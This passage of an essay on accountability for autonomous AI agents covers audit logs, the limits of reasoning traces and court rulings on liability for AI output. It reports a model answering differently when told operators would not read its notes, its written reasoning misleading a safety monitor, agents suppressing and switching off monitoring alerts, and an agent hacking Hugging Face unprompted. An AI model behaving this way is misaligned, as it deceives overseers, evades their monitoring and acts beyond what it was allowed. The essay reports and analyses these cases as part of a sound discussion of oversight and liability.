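A complete log of an agent's actions does not necessarily show why it took them. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as evidence of what it believed, but later tests cast doubt on that interpretation. When investigators paused a copy of the run and asked whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. The rate rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

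The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when investigators removed the reasoning. Someone reviewing the dosing agent after an outbreak should likewise start with its actions and sensor readings, and read its explanations last.

Digital signatures would not reveal influences outside the record, such as a manager telling the operator in person to stop overriding the agent. Du and Chen acknowledge this limit, and also assume that nobody has stolen a signing key. Their method can replay events exactly only if the same model is available under controlled conditions. A utility that rents its model could often only repeat the events many times and estimate how likely the result was. If the supplier had retired the model, the utility could not do this either.

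Agents may also interfere with the record. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The dosing agent's log should therefore be on a computer that the agent cannot control.

The main problem with logs is that they start after the design decisions have been made. The flight recorders showed MCAS pushing the nose down, but investigators learned from emails and interviews why Boeing had let it depend on one sensor. For the dosing agent, the equivalent records would be the safety case, the test results, the objections that engineers raised and the name of whoever overruled them. A utility's lawyers might want to discard these records more than any others, but the chief engineer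 should keep them too.

### The defence that the system acted by itself

Courts have rarely let companies disclaim responsibility for their software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal's reasoning is hard to fault, because the airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions.

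On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich dealt with a harder version of the question when it ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). German courts had long treated search engines as indirect contributors, liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation, according to PPC Land. The Munich court held Google directly liable because the summaries, unlike a list of links, were new content of Google's own. The Decoder (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that users could check the sources themselves. The court issued a temporary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

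A court in Aachen reached a similar result on more cautious grounds. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, had shown users a false claim that a doctor had a criminal conviction, after confusing him with another former professor. The doctor reported the mistake to Google the day he learned of it, but Google declined to act. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* ("Google is liable for AI Mode"), explains that the court held Google responsible as a *Störer*, someone who contributes to a violation without committing it directly. Even if a company could not have predicted a particular false answer, it cannot use that excuse once the victim has reported the answer.

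Both German decisions show that courts can assign responsibility for an AI system's output without first deciding whether anyone could have predicted it. They don't show that anyone at Google deserved blame, because a German court can order someone to stop a violation without finding them at fault, much as courts can order a company to pay under strict liability.

Criminal law is harder to apply, because many crimes depend on what a person intended. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the main US law against hacking could apply to a company whose agent broke into a system without instructions. The law's central offences require intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its models to enter Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says a British law from 1990 may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do such harm.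 Legislators could close this gap in criminal law by making the reckless release itself a crime.

Plaintiffs can already bring civil claims over the release. Hugging Face's chief executive had no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, but California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Boone reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance for knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had found, and that it had strengthened its safeguards. If every lab does have the problem, OpenAI may be able to show more easily that it was no more careless than its competitors, but the next incident is also easier to foresee.

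The court had not ruled by early December. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the main dispute as whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. On either view, the company that released the agent could be sued, and it cannot avoid the case merely by blaming the agent.
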